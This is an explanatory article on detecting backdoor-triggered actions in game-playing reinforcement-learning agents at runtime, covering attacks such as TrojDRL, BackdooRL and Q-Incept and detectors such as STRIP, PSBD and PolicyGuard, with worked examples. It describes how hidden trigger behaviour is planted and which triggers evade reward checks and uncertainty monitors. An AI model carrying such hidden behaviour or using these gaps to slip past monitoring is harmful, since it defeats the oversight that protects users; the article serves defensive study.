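# Detecting backdoor-triggered actions at runtime from uncertainty signals in sequential decision-making agents

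## What is a backdoored agent, and what can a monitor see while it acts?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker chooses and plants in an agent during training. It stays hidden until a particular pattern or event, called the trigger, appears. Runtime detection aims to catch this behaviour while the agent is acting, early enough for someone to step in. The detectors discussed here compute an uncertainty score at every decision, which measures either the agent's uncertainty about what to do or a separate model's uncertainty about what the agent is doing. Researchers have tested them mostly on agents that play simulated games.

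Backdoors are largely a supply-chain problem. Training an agent takes computing power and a suitable simulator, so a user may hire a contractor to train one or download one that is already trained. Whoever trained the agent could have planted a backdoor. Ordinary acceptance testing offers little protection because a backdoored agent performs well until the trigger appears.

### The vocabulary, in a game of Breakout

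In the Atari game Breakout, an agent moves a paddle at the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play while the ball breaks the bricks above. The agent receives an observation of the game's current state, which consists of the last few frames of the screen, and chooses one of four actions: move left, move right, launch the ball, or do nothing. The game then moves to its next state and returns a reward if a brick breaks. One observation and the action that follows it make a step. A complete run of the game is an episode, and the record of that run is a trajectory.

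The policy, written π, is the function by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. It usually gives a probability for each action, from which the agent draws one or takes the likeliest. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the work described below, a neural network computes the policy.

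The effects of a mistake carry over to later steps. If a backdoor makes an agent steer the paddle away from the ball for ten steps, the agent begins the eleventh in a position it would rarely have reached otherwise. Later steps may therefore look unusual to a monitor even when the backdoor is no longer active and the agent is playing well.

### Two policies in one agent

The standard definition of a backdoored policy comes from Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*:

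π(s) = π_fail(s) if triggered, and π_win(s) otherwise

The policy π_win plays to win, and π_fail plays to lose as fast as it can. An if-statement that switches between them would be easy to find in the agent's code, so Wang and colleagues put both behaviours into a single neural network, where no such branch is visible. But a defender who cannot inspect the agent's code would miss the if-statement too. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) therefore treats the hard-coded version as a practical threat in its own right and tests its detector against both versions.

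An attacker might want something other than to make the agent lose. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, in which the backdoored policy stays close to a clean one on ordinary inputs and moves close to the attacker's chosen behaviour on triggered inputs. Neither match has to be exact, and some detectors try to exploit the remaining difference.

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) also requires that a clean agent perform about as well with the trigger present as without it. Otherwise, any picture that confuses agents in general would count as a trigger.

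### What a trigger looks like to a defender

Some triggers are patterns added to the observation. Kiourti and colleagues present TrojDRL as the first such attack on deep reinforcement learning agents. Its trigger is a three-by-three-pixel patch in a corner of the screen. Agents trained towards one target action chose it 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the patch was visible. In Breakout, the backdoored agents lost a life after an average of 20 to 26 consecutive triggered states, depending on the variant of the attack, while a standard agent shown the same patch lasted an average of 723 states. Without the patch, the backdoored agents averaged 621 to 741 states and the standard agent 613, with large spreads around all of these means. A tester who only watched them play without the patch would therefore have had no reason to reject the backdoored agents.

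TrojDRL and its early successors tended to need rewards outside the range that the game can produce, which left a trace in the training record. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) introduces Q-Incept, an attack that also links a pattern in the observation to one target action but keeps every reward within natural bounds. A defender who relies on checking the training rewards for outliers would probably miss it. At the higher of the two poisoning rates in the paper's main comparison, Q-Incept succeeded 100 per cent of the time in five of seven environments, 93 per cent in a network-defence task and 62 per cent in a simplified driving task. The paper also reports little loss of normal performance.

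Rathbun and colleagues found Breakout the easiest environment to attack, and suggest that this is because the player can often stand still for many steps without consequence. But if the trigger makes the agent stand still when it would have done so anyway, the action is no evidence of the trigger, and a monitor could detect it only from the observation.

The other main type of trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent. Wang and colleagues' attack, BackdooRL, works in two-player contests between simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants". The contests are a race to opposite finish lines, a game in which one player blocks the other's way, and sumo. The attacker controls the opponent and does not tamper with the victim's observations. In the main experiments, the trigger was the opponent staying still. The victim's winning rate fell by between 17 percentage points (from 28.1 to 10.9 per cent,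 in sumo) and 37 percentage points (from 47.1 to 9.9 per cent, in the humanoid race). In that race, however, the victim also lost less often, because the tie rate rose from 0.7 to 69.3 per cent.

In this attack, everything the victim sees is physically possible in the game, so there is no foreign object to detect. The victim's network also has a memory, so the losing behaviour can continue after the opponent has returned to normal play. A triggered step, meaning a step at which the agent acts under an active backdoor, may therefore come with an observation that no longer contains the trigger. Yu and colleagues distinguish instant triggers, which sit in a single observation, from sequential triggers, which stretch over several steps. In-distribution triggers, made of elements that could plausibly occur in the normal environment, are even harder to detect.

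### The policy, the episode or the step

A defender can ask whether a policy contains a backdoor, whether an episode contained a trigger, or whether the agent is acting under a trigger at the current step.

Two defences from 2023 examine the policy as a whole. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues) trains an artificial opponent to search for moves that make the suspect agent's reward collapse. Using several randomised copies of the game, it distinguished all the backdoored agents from the benign ones in its tests, which included 50 of each for every type of agent and game. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues) looks for a change to the observation that the agent's own value function, its estimate of future reward, rates highly, and then checks whether applying that change lowers the real reward. Both methods require running the agent many times before deployment, and BIRD also requires access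 to the value function. They judge whether an agent is backdoored, but do not predict when it will misbehave. Rathbun and colleagues count BIRD among the defences that an adaptive attacker can evade, although their main-text experiment tests a different defence, which filters the trigger out of the observation.

At the episode level, a defender can examine a finished trajectory. SHINE, a 2024 defence, identifies triggered steps this way, but Guo and Huang point out that it needs the complete episode first.

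To stop an attack in progress, a monitor must judge each step as it happens. At step t it has only the observations and actions up to and including t. Ideally it gives its answer after the agent has chosen an action and before the action takes effect. The most obvious evidence, that the agent starts to lose, arrives too late for this. In the two-player games, Guo and colleagues found that the drop in a triggered agent's reward became a reliable sign only after about 40 steps, and their method waits for 50. The losing policies that Wang and colleagues trained needed on average 40 to 63 steps to lose the three humanoid games and 223 to lose the race between ants, so a humanoid has often lost by the time the drop in reward is reliable.

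The margin is smaller in Atari games. The 20 to 26 states in Breakout are averages, and Guo and Huang report that task failure takes at least about 7 consecutive malicious steps in their Atari games and 10 in their two-player games. A useful monitor probably has to react within a few steps.

### What the monitor has to work with

How well a monitor can do this depends on how much of the agent the defender can see. The possibilities, some of which a defender may hold together, are:

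- Observations and actions only. This is black-box access: the defender sees the screen and the move "left", but neither the policy's parameters nor the probabilities behind the move. Guo and Huang's detector works under this restriction.
- Action probabilities. The move "left" may have had a probability of 0.97 or of 0.40, and the probabilities of the other actions tell the defender which alternatives were close. Yu and colleagues compare these probabilities with their averages and spreads in clean runs.
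- Internal activations, the numbers that the units inside the network produce on the way to a decision. Yu and colleagues cite a runtime detector by Vyas and colleagues, from 2024, which searches these for unusual patterns.
- A clean environment, which is a test setting, assumed free of triggers, where the defender can let the agent play and record its normal behaviour.

The clean environment comes in addition to any of the other three. The methods of Guo and Huang and of Yu and colleagues both depend on records of clean behaviour. Guo and Huang make the record from the suspect agent's own play. This works as long as no trigger occurs, because a backdoored policy then plays normally, following π_win. If a trigger did occur during testing, the attacker's behaviour would be recorded as normal. The record can also go out of date, and Guo and Huang concede that a clean environment may not be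 available when the deployment environment differs greatly from the test environment.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

With a record of normal behaviour, the defender can build a model of the agent and measure the model's uncertainty at each new step. This uncertainty can have two quite different causes.

Suppose that whenever the ball is high on the screen, the agent moves left half the time and right half the time. If a defender estimates the probability p of moving left from n = 4 such moments, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n) = √(0.25/4) = 0.25, so the estimate is very imprecise. After 10,000 moments the standard error is only 0.005, but the next move is still just as hard to predict, because its variance, p(1−p), is still 0.25. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, which is a model's uncertainty from lack of relevant data, but it doesn't reduce randomness in the world, which the technical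 literature also calls aleatoric uncertainty.

The epistemic part is more useful to a monitor, because a score that mixed the two would raise alarms whenever the agent faced a free choice between left and right, however often it had faced that choice before. Guo and Huang use a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that gives each prediction a mean and a variance. After training, the variance is high far from the training data, so they treat it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They assume that triggered steps fall in these unfamiliar regions. However, a rare but legitimate position is also unfamiliar and could cause a false alarm, while a well-disguised trigger may produce steps that look like any others, which the monitor would miss.

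The agent's own action probabilities measure how strongly it favours each action, which is separate from how familiar the situation is. An agent can put 99 per cent of its probability on one action in a situation that no one has ever recorded. The TrojDRL agents seem to have done much the same, since they obeyed the patch almost perfectly. At such a step, the agent's uncertainty is low, but the uncertainty of the model of its normal behaviour should be high. "Uncertainty" in a detector's description is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which of the two it refers to.

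### Measuring a detector

To judge a detector, researchers let it score steps that they already know to be triggered or benign. Imagine nine steps and a detector that gives higher scores to more suspicious ones:

| Kind of step | Scores |
|---|---|
| Benign (5) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Triggered (4) | 0.25, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.40, the detector flags three of the four triggered steps, so its recall, the share of triggered steps it flags, is 0.75. It also flags one of the five benign steps, so its false-positive rate, the share of benign steps it flags, is 0.20. A threshold of 0.22 would flag every triggered step but raise the false-positive rate to 0.40. A threshold of 0.65 would eliminate the false alarms but reduce recall to 0.50.

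AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random triggered step scores higher than a random benign one. The four triggered and five benign steps form 20 pairs. The triggered step at 0.25 scores higher than three benign steps, the one at 0.50 scores higher than four, and the other two score higher than all five. The triggered step therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the AUROC is well below 0.5, triggered steps tend to score lower, and a defender who knew this in advance could reverse the score to detect them.

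Guo and Huang report an AUROC of 0.843 for their detector against Q-Incept in the game Pong, with a recall of 0.753 and a false-positive rate of 0.101. These figures do not measure how early in an attack the detector raised an alarm. A detector that missed the start of every attack and caught only the later steps could have the same recall as one that fired immediately, but it would be far less useful for intervening. Detection delay measures this separately by counting the steps between the start of an anomaly and the first alarm.

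## Does a trigger make the agent itself more uncertain or less?

A backdoored agent can be confident at a step that is unfamiliar to a model of its normal behaviour. An alarm for high uncertainty could therefore miss the step if it measures the agent's own uncertainty, but catch it if it measures how unfamiliar the step is to the model.

The usual measure of an agent's uncertainty about its next move is policy entropy. If the policy gives action a the probability π(a|s) in state s, its entropy is

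H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

where the sum runs over all the actions. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability. With four actions it cannot exceed ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, which it reaches when each action has a probability of 0.25. Here are two steps from an imaginary game of Breakout:

| Step | Left | Right | Launch | Do nothing | Entropy (nats) |
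|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| Triggered | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

An alarm that fires above 1 nat would flag the harmless step and miss the attack.

### High entropy as a sign of an unfamiliar state

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) proposed treating high entropy as an alarm for a different problem, recognising states an agent never met in training. They reasoned that playing well mostly means not playing at random, so training should lower entropy in the states the agent meets, but not necessarily in others.

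Sedlmeier and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a platform game that can generate new levels. They did 40 training runs on four levels each, kept the eight whose agents reached the maximum score, and compared states from the training levels with states from new ones. Entropy fell during training, but the finished policies separated the two kinds of state poorly, with a median AUROC of 0.63 and a range from 0.52 to 0.76. Snapshots of the policies after their first update did better, with a median of 0.74, while three general anomaly detectors fitted to the observations had medians of 0.65 to 0.69. The researchers suggest that the network first learns general features of the game and later concentrates on those that help it play. A defender who downloads an agent normally has only the finished policy, so the median of 0.63 is the relevant result.

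The experiment did not include backdoors, and the reasoning behind it predicts the opposite for them. The attacker trains the policy on triggered states, so these are not unfamiliar to the agent, and its entropy should fall there too. The TrojDRL agents, for example, obeyed the patch at least 99 per cent of the time. If an agent with four actions draws each move from its probabilities, this means an average probability of about 0.99 for the target action, and its average entropy at those steps cannot be above about 0.07 nats. (If it always takes the likeliest action instead, its obedience reveals much less about the probabilities.)

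### STRIP and predictions that stay too stable

Research on image classifiers had already turned this kind of confidence into a warning sign. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, exploit a weakness of triggers that work on every input, which is that they override everything else in the picture. Their detector deliberately damages each incoming image to see whether the prediction survives:

1. It makes N copies of the image and blends each with a different clean image, drawn at random from a small set that the defender holds.
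2. The classifier gives class probabilities for every blend.
3. The detector computes the entropy of each set of probabilities and averages the N results.
4. If the average is at or below a threshold, it flags the original image.

In one example, a small square in the corner makes the classifier label any handwritten digit as a 7. When a clean 8 is blended with other digits, the classifier's predictions vary widely, but when the 8 has the square, it predicts 7 for every blend.

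Gao and colleagues describe the signal as the randomness of the predictions across blends, but their formula averages the entropy of each prediction. If the classifier called one blend a 3 and the next a 5, with complete certainty each time, the average entropy would be zero even though the prediction had changed. The method works because a blend of two clean images usually leaves the classifier unsure. This may not hold for an agent, which could confidently move left on one blend of game screens and right on another.

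The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the average entropies of those images and place the threshold so that, for example, 1 per cent of them fall below it. They tried several triggers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the test with a small trigger, the clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30, which put the threshold at 0.28, and the detector missed none of the 2,000 triggered images. The worst result at this setting was for the square on handwritten digits, where the detector missed 1.85 per cent, although the paper's text gives a rate below 1 per cent for every case. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough and added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6, so a monitor could probably run the method at every step of many tasks.

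STRIP is much weaker if the trigger works only on certain kinds of image. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that turned seven classes of CIFAR-10 image into "horse" 98 per cent of the time, but only 20 per cent of ships and 12 per cent of trucks. They say STRIP appears ineffective against this backdoor unless the defender has examples of triggered images. An agent's backdoor could be similarly selective, such as a patch that works only while the ball is falling. Blending is also unlikely to help when an opponent's earlier moves activated the backdoor, because the current observation may not contain the trigger. Guo and Huang compare STRIP with other defences on game-playing agents.

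### Disturbing the network instead of the input

Dropout switches off a random share of a neural network's units. Engineers normally use it only during training, to keep the network from depending too heavily on a few of them. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time and runs the same input through the network T times. Each pass uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different output ŷₜ. The variance of these outputs serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty:

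Var(ŷ) ≈ (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ( (1/T) Σ ŷₜ )²

Suppose five passes give a class the probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.7 and the mean of their squares is 0.51, so the variance is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, the standard deviation would be about 0.005. The idea is that the altered networks agree when the training data determined the answer and disagree otherwise.

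Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, used dropout to look for both unusual sensitivity and unusual stability. The sensitive inputs are adversarial examples, which are ordinary images with small changes calculated to fool an unaltered classifier. These changes push an image only just across the boundary between two classes, so a slight disturbance of the network often changes the prediction. A trigger has to work on any image, so it tends to push images far beyond the boundary, and the prediction survives even a strong disturbance. Jin and colleagues therefore look first for predictions that change under a little dropout, then for predictions that stay the same under a lot.

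The second stage separated triggered from clean images for a traffic-sign classifier and two face-recognition models, but failed for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Jin and colleagues think the backdoor in such a simple network occupies only a few units, so dropout disrupts it as easily as it disrupts normal recognition. This is a concern for agents, because policies for simple tasks can also be small. Their main version of the test adds random noise to the network's weights instead of using dropout, and it worked better on the digits. Its AUROC against backdoors ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four models, but running each image through 100 altered networks took 230 to 437 milliseconds.

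### Where plain dropout failed, and what PSBD changed

In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) also expected networks to be less uncertain about triggered images, because earlier research had indicated that networks learn triggers more easily than natural image features. To check this, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with some poisoned images and measured the standard deviation of the top class's probability across dropout passes.

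As expected, the network was less uncertain about triggered images than clean ones under BadNets, an attack that uses a fixed patch. But under WaNet, which subtly warps the whole image, its uncertainty about triggered images sometimes matched or exceeded its uncertainty about clean ones. Under Adaptive-Blend, which overlays a faint second picture, it was slightly more uncertain about triggered images than about clean training images. WaNet and Adaptive-Blend also add training images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, which probably makes the network's response to the trigger less automatic and so less stable when units are missing.

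Li and colleagues then tried to widen the gap between triggered and clean training images by tripling each image's pixel values, hoping to damage the natural features more than the trigger. Under WaNet, the gap became even smaller.

Checking whether dropout changed an image's predicted class worked better. Li and colleagues found that at a suitable dropout rate, about 80 per cent of clean images changed class, while triggered images hardly ever did. On CIFAR-10, almost all the clean images that changed moved to the attacker's target class. The researchers call this movement prediction shift. They argue that training on the trigger builds especially strong paths through the network to the target class, and that these paths determine the prediction once dropout removes the details that identify a clean image.

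PSBD therefore measures how far the original prediction falls, instead of how much the dropout passes vary among themselves:

PSU(x) = P(x) − (1/k) Σ Pᵢ(x)

PSU stands for prediction shift uncertainty. P(x) is the probability of the predicted class without dropout, and Pᵢ(x) is the probability of that same class in the i-th of k passes with dropout. A low value marks the image as suspicious. Some invented numbers show the difference:

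| Image | Without dropout | Three passes with dropout | Standard deviation | PSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.85 |
| Triggered | 0.99 | 0.97, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.008 | 0.02 |

The outputs are similar across passes for both images, so their standard deviations are of little use. But for the clean image, the passes consistently give a different answer from the original one, and PSU measures this change.

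With this change, recall on CIFAR-10 was 1.000 for WaNet, with a false-positive rate of 0.116, and 0.982 for Adaptive-Blend, with a false-positive rate of 0.184. Averaged over seven attacks, recall was 0.994 and the false-positive rate was 0.136. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the averages were 0.929 and 0.121. Li and colleagues also trained backdoored models to give clean images a low PSU, which should have hidden the triggered images among them, but recall was still at least 0.967. They acknowledge that the method rests mainly on empirical findings rather than theory.

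The same comparison included STRIP, which flagged 5 per cent of the WaNet images on CIFAR-10 and 10 per cent of the clean ones, so suspiciously stable predictions were more common among the clean images. Low uncertainty is therefore not a universal sign of a trigger, even for image classifiers.

PSBD cannot be applied to a running agent without changes. It screens a training set and chooses its dropout rate by comparing that set with a clean one, but someone who downloads a finished policy usually has no training set to examine. False positives would also be a much bigger problem. Discarding 13.6 per cent of the clean images from a training set is tolerable, but a monitor with the same rate would raise a false alarm about once every seven benign steps. The results from STRIP, PSBD and Jin and colleagues also all come from image classifiers, where one prediction does not affect the next input.

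### Disagreement among an agent's value estimates

Research on detecting unfamiliar states in reinforcement learning has mostly used high uncertainty as the signal. Many agents choose actions by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) took high epistemic uncertainty in this estimate for the chosen action as a sign that the agent had not seen the state before (*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

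Sedlmeier and colleagues trained agents to cross a 12-by-4 grid from the left half to a target in the right half, then tested them with the two sides swapped. One type of agent used a bootstrap ensemble, in which ten output units share the rest of the network but learn from different random subsets of the data. Its uncertainty, measured as the variance of the ten estimates, was higher in the swapped grid throughout training, as it should be. Monte Carlo dropout, with ten passes, was less reliable. Its uncertainty was sometimes higher in the swapped grid, particularly early on, but the order reversed during training. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier work that the randomness of basic dropout does not shrink as data accumulate. However, a version that learns its own dropout rates, and so should have adapted, did no better.

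A follow-up by Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), added an alarm threshold equal to the mean uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation. If those uncertainties were normally distributed, about 16 per cent of familiar cases would exceed it. The dropout version failed, but the ensembles again gave reliable results and became more accurate as the test environment differed more from the training environment.

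Neither experiment tested backdoors, where the result depends on who supplied the training data. The attacker ensures that a backdoored agent sees many triggered steps during training. If there were 10,000 such steps and each unit in the ensemble learned from a random 20 per cent, each would still see about 2,000 examples of the same behaviour, so the ten estimates should agree closely. An ensemble supplied with a backdoored agent would then show low uncertainty under the trigger, and an alarm for high uncertainty would miss it. For the alarm to work as intended, the defender would have to train the ensemble on clean data.

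Later anomaly detectors for agents have often used a separate model. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes several that learn to predict the next state and treat a large prediction error as an anomaly. Its own, simpler detector takes each recent stretch of observations, computes the mean and the similarity of the latest observation to those before it, and compares both with records of earlier behaviour. Research on these detectors has focused on problems such as noisy sensors and altered gravity rather than backdoors. But if the defender fits such a model to clean records, the attacker has not trained it to expect the trigger, so a high score is the natural warning sign. The same reasoning applies to the posterior variance in Guo and Huang's detector.

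### When to expect each direction

Whether a trigger raises or lowers the agent's own uncertainty depends largely on what the attacker trained the agent to do. A trigger that reliably produces a single action should lower the entropy. An attacker who only wants the agent to fail could train it to act at random, which would raise the entropy towards its maximum. The effect is harder to predict for the losing policies of Wang and colleagues, because losing quickly also takes skill, and a skilled loser isn't obviously more or less random than a skilled winner.

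A backdoor that works only part of the time could also raise the policy's entropy. In the simplified driving task, Rathbun and colleagues' attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time. If a policy splits its probability equally between the attacker's action and the normal one, its entropy is 0.69 nats, even if either behaviour alone would have an entropy close to zero.

A defender who does not know which case to expect could use a two-sided test, which raises an alarm if the score is unusually low or unusually high. This has a cost. Suppose the benign scores follow a normal distribution and the defender accepts a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. A test for low scores alone puts its threshold 1.64 standard deviations below the mean. A two-sided test has to divide the 5 per cent between both ends, which moves the thresholds out to 1.96 standard deviations on either side. If triggered scores have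 the same spread but a mean two standard deviations away, recall is as follows:

| Effect of the trigger on the score | Test for low scores only | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by two standard deviations | 64% | 52% |
| Raises it by two standard deviations | about 0.01% | 52% |

Giving up 12 percentage points of recall to protect against an almost complete failure is reasonable, so the two-sided test is justified for scores whose direction the attacker can influence, such as policy entropy or the variance of a value ensemble that came with the agent. The defender must choose the test in advance, because trying both directions on known attacks and reporting the better AUROC would overstate how well the detector works against an unknown attack. Jin and colleagues' two stages are a partial precedent, but each stage has its own level of disturbance and tests in only one direction.

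A two-sided test is less justified when the uncertainty comes from a separate model of normal behaviour. Low epistemic uncertainty in such a model usually means it was trained on many similar steps, so an alarm for low uncertainty would mostly flag the agent's most routine behaviour.

Policy entropy has a similar problem, because a good policy is often confident for good reasons. When the ball is about to land far to the left of the paddle, a probability of 0.97 for moving left is appropriate. If 30 per cent of benign steps had an entropy of 0.17 nats or less, any entropy threshold that caught the triggered step in the Breakout example would also flag all of them. The triggered step is suspicious because the agent is confident in a situation where it is normally undecided, or in an action it normally avoids. To recognise this, the defender needs a record of what the agent usually does in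 similar situations. Yu and colleagues use such a record to compute a drift score from the action probabilities, and flag a step when the score passes a threshold. A defender with only black-box access has to infer the agent's usual behaviour from its observations and moves.

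## How does a model of normal behaviour give each step an uncertainty score?

PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang's detector, works in four stages:

1. The defender lets the agent play in a clean environment and records the observations, actions and final reward of each episode.
2. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, turns each step and the history before it into a list of numbers called an embedding.
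3. A Gaussian process uses the embeddings to predict the final reward. Training adjusts the network and the Gaussian process together.
4. Once the agent is in use, the detector computes the Gaussian process's variance at each new step and treats a high value as suspicious.

The model of normal behaviour predicts the final reward because it came from research with a different purpose. The choice is odd here because the detector never uses the prediction.

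### A model built to explain wins and losses

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) looks for the steps that decide the result of an episode. It assumes access to the agent's observations, actions and rewards, but not to its policy or value function. It therefore trains a separate model to predict the final reward from the whole episode, and measures how much weight that model gives each step. In a Pong episode that the agent won, the most important steps were those when it hit the ball. In an episode that it lost, they were the last few steps, when it missed.

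*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups EDGE with other methods that pick out the important elements of a trajectory. But Guo, Wu and colleagues also noted, as a side benefit, that a Gaussian process provides the uncertainty of its outputs. Guo and Huang used this uncertainty as their alarm signal.

In its original task, the model correctly predicted the winner of 99.9 per cent of test episodes in Pong and over 99 per cent in two games between simulated humanoids, according to the supplement to *EDGE*. A simpler recurrent network reached 88.9 per cent in Pong by classifying every episode as a win, which implies that the agent lost only about one test episode in nine. If an agent won every recorded episode, a model could predict the reward perfectly without using the observations or actions, and its embeddings might be useless for telling steps apart. A defender who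 records a very strong agent should check for this.

### Turning a step and its history into numbers

Guo and Huang collect 20,000 episodes of at most 200 steps each. In the Atari games, an observation is a stack of four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, which a convolutional network, a type designed for images, reduces to a shorter list zₜ. In the two-player games, the observation is already a list of physical quantities, and a small ordinary network processes it. The recurrent network then combines zₜ with the action aₜ and its own previous output:

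hₜ = GRU([zₜ, aₜ], hₜ₋₁)

A GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a standard type of recurrent network. The step embedding hₜ has 256 numbers in the Atari games and 128 in the others. Because the action is part of the input, moving the paddle towards a falling ball and moving it away can give different embeddings, even if the screen is identical. The embedding can also reflect an opponent's strange behaviour a few steps earlier, because hₜ₋₁ carries information forward.

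At the end of the episode, another small network turns the last step embedding, h_T, into an embedding e of the whole episode.

Because the network is trained to predict the reward, all these embeddings tend to capture whatever helps with that prediction. This could be a weakness, because the clean recordings never contain a trigger patch, so training does not teach the network to represent one. The patch may still affect the embedding, but the action and its consequences are probably more reliable evidence. If the triggered action also makes little difference to the result in clean play, its embedding could be close to those of ordinary steps.

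### What the Gaussian process adds

A Gaussian process treats the unknown values of a function as random variables with a joint normal distribution. Before training, every value has the same variance. A kernel gives the covariance between any two values, and this model uses the squared exponential kernel, whose simplest form is:

k(h, h′) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the two embeddings, and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With ℓ = 1, the kernel value is 0.88 for two embeddings 0.5 apart and 0.14 for two embeddings 2 apart. If the model has learned the function's value at one embedding, it can therefore infer a lot about the value 0.5 away but very little about the value 2 away.

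The Gaussian process gives each step one hidden number, f, and a weighted sum of these numbers predicts the final reward. For games that end in a win or a loss, Guo, Wu and colleagues convert the weighted sum into probabilities of winning and losing. The uncertainty score measures uncertainty about f at the current step, not about the reward, so computing it doesn't require knowing how the episode will end or whether the prediction is right.

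The model is additive, which means that f is the sum of two independent Gaussian processes. One compares individual steps through their embeddings, and the other compares whole episodes. The combined kernel is

k = αₜ² k_step(h, h′) + αₑ² k_episode(e, e′)

where training sets the weights αₜ and αₑ. The episode part helps with explanation because episodes with the same result tend to resemble one another. In Pong and in Kick-And-Defend, a penalty-kick game between humanoids, the *EDGE* supplement reports that the episodes fell into two clusters, one of wins and one of losses.

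### Replacing four million steps with a few hundred points

Twenty thousand episodes of 200 steps contain four million steps. An exact Gaussian process would need a table of covariances between every pair of steps, with 16 trillion entries, and the amount of computation would grow with the cube of the number of steps. The model therefore summarises the recordings with M inducing points. These are locations in the space of embeddings, not recorded steps, and training moves them to where they best help the model predict rewards. Each point has two halves, one for comparison with a step embedding and one for comparison with an episode embedding. With 600 points, the table of covariances between them has only 360,000 entries.

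The model must also estimate the function's values at the inducing points, written u. It describes them by a normal distribution q(u) with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Training chooses this distribution, along with everything else in the model, by maximising

E[log p(y | f)] − KL[q(u) ‖ p(u)]

The expectation is larger when the model gives the recorded rewards y a high probability. The KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(u) is from p(u), the distribution assumed before training. It stops the model from becoming more certain about u than the recordings justify. Researchers call the whole expression the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the data.

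### The variance formula, with numbers

After training, the variance at the current step xₜ is

U(xₜ) = Kₜₜ − KₜZ K_ZZ⁻¹ K_Zₜ + KₜZ K_ZZ⁻¹ Σ K_ZZ⁻¹ K_Zₜ

KₜZ is the list of kernel values between the current step and each inducing point, K_Zₜ is the same list written as a column, and K_ZZ holds the kernel values among the inducing points themselves. The three terms have different roles:

- Kₜₜ is the prior variance, the uncertainty before the model takes any recordings into account. It is the same for every step.
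- KₜZ K_ZZ⁻¹ K_Zₜ is the reduction that would follow if the model knew the values at the inducing points exactly. It is large when the step is close to some of them. The inverse matrix prevents double counting when several inducing points lie close together.
- KₜZ K_ZZ⁻¹ Σ K_ZZ⁻¹ K_Zₜ adds some uncertainty back, because the model has only estimated those values.

With one inducing point, a kernel of length scale 1 and no episode part, the matrices become single numbers. Kₜₜ and K_ZZ are both 1, and KₜZ is k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the step to the inducing point. If the remaining variance at the inducing point is Σ = 0.1, the formula becomes

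U = 1 − k² + 0.1k²

| Distance d | Kernel value k | Reduction k² | Added back 0.1k² | Variance U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A benign step half a unit from familiar behaviour would score 0.30, and a triggered step two units away would score 0.98. The score hardly changes beyond that distance, so it can separate familiar steps from unfamiliar ones but cannot rank unfamiliar steps by how strange they are. A rare but harmless position could score as high as a real attack.

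Scores in a trained detector can be much lower than those in the table. Guo and Huang report an interquartile mean of about 0.035 for benign steps in one experiment. This figure is not directly comparable with the example's scores, because a real model has many inducing points and its prior variance depends on the learned weights αₜ and αₑ.

The score depends on Σ as well as the distance. If the recordings contained no information about the function at the inducing point, Σ would still be 1, and U would be 1 − k² + k² = 1 at every distance. A low score therefore requires both a similar step in the recordings and recorded rewards that narrow down the function's value there. Steps that have little influence on the result might keep a high variance even though the agent performs them constantly, which would be another source of false alarms.

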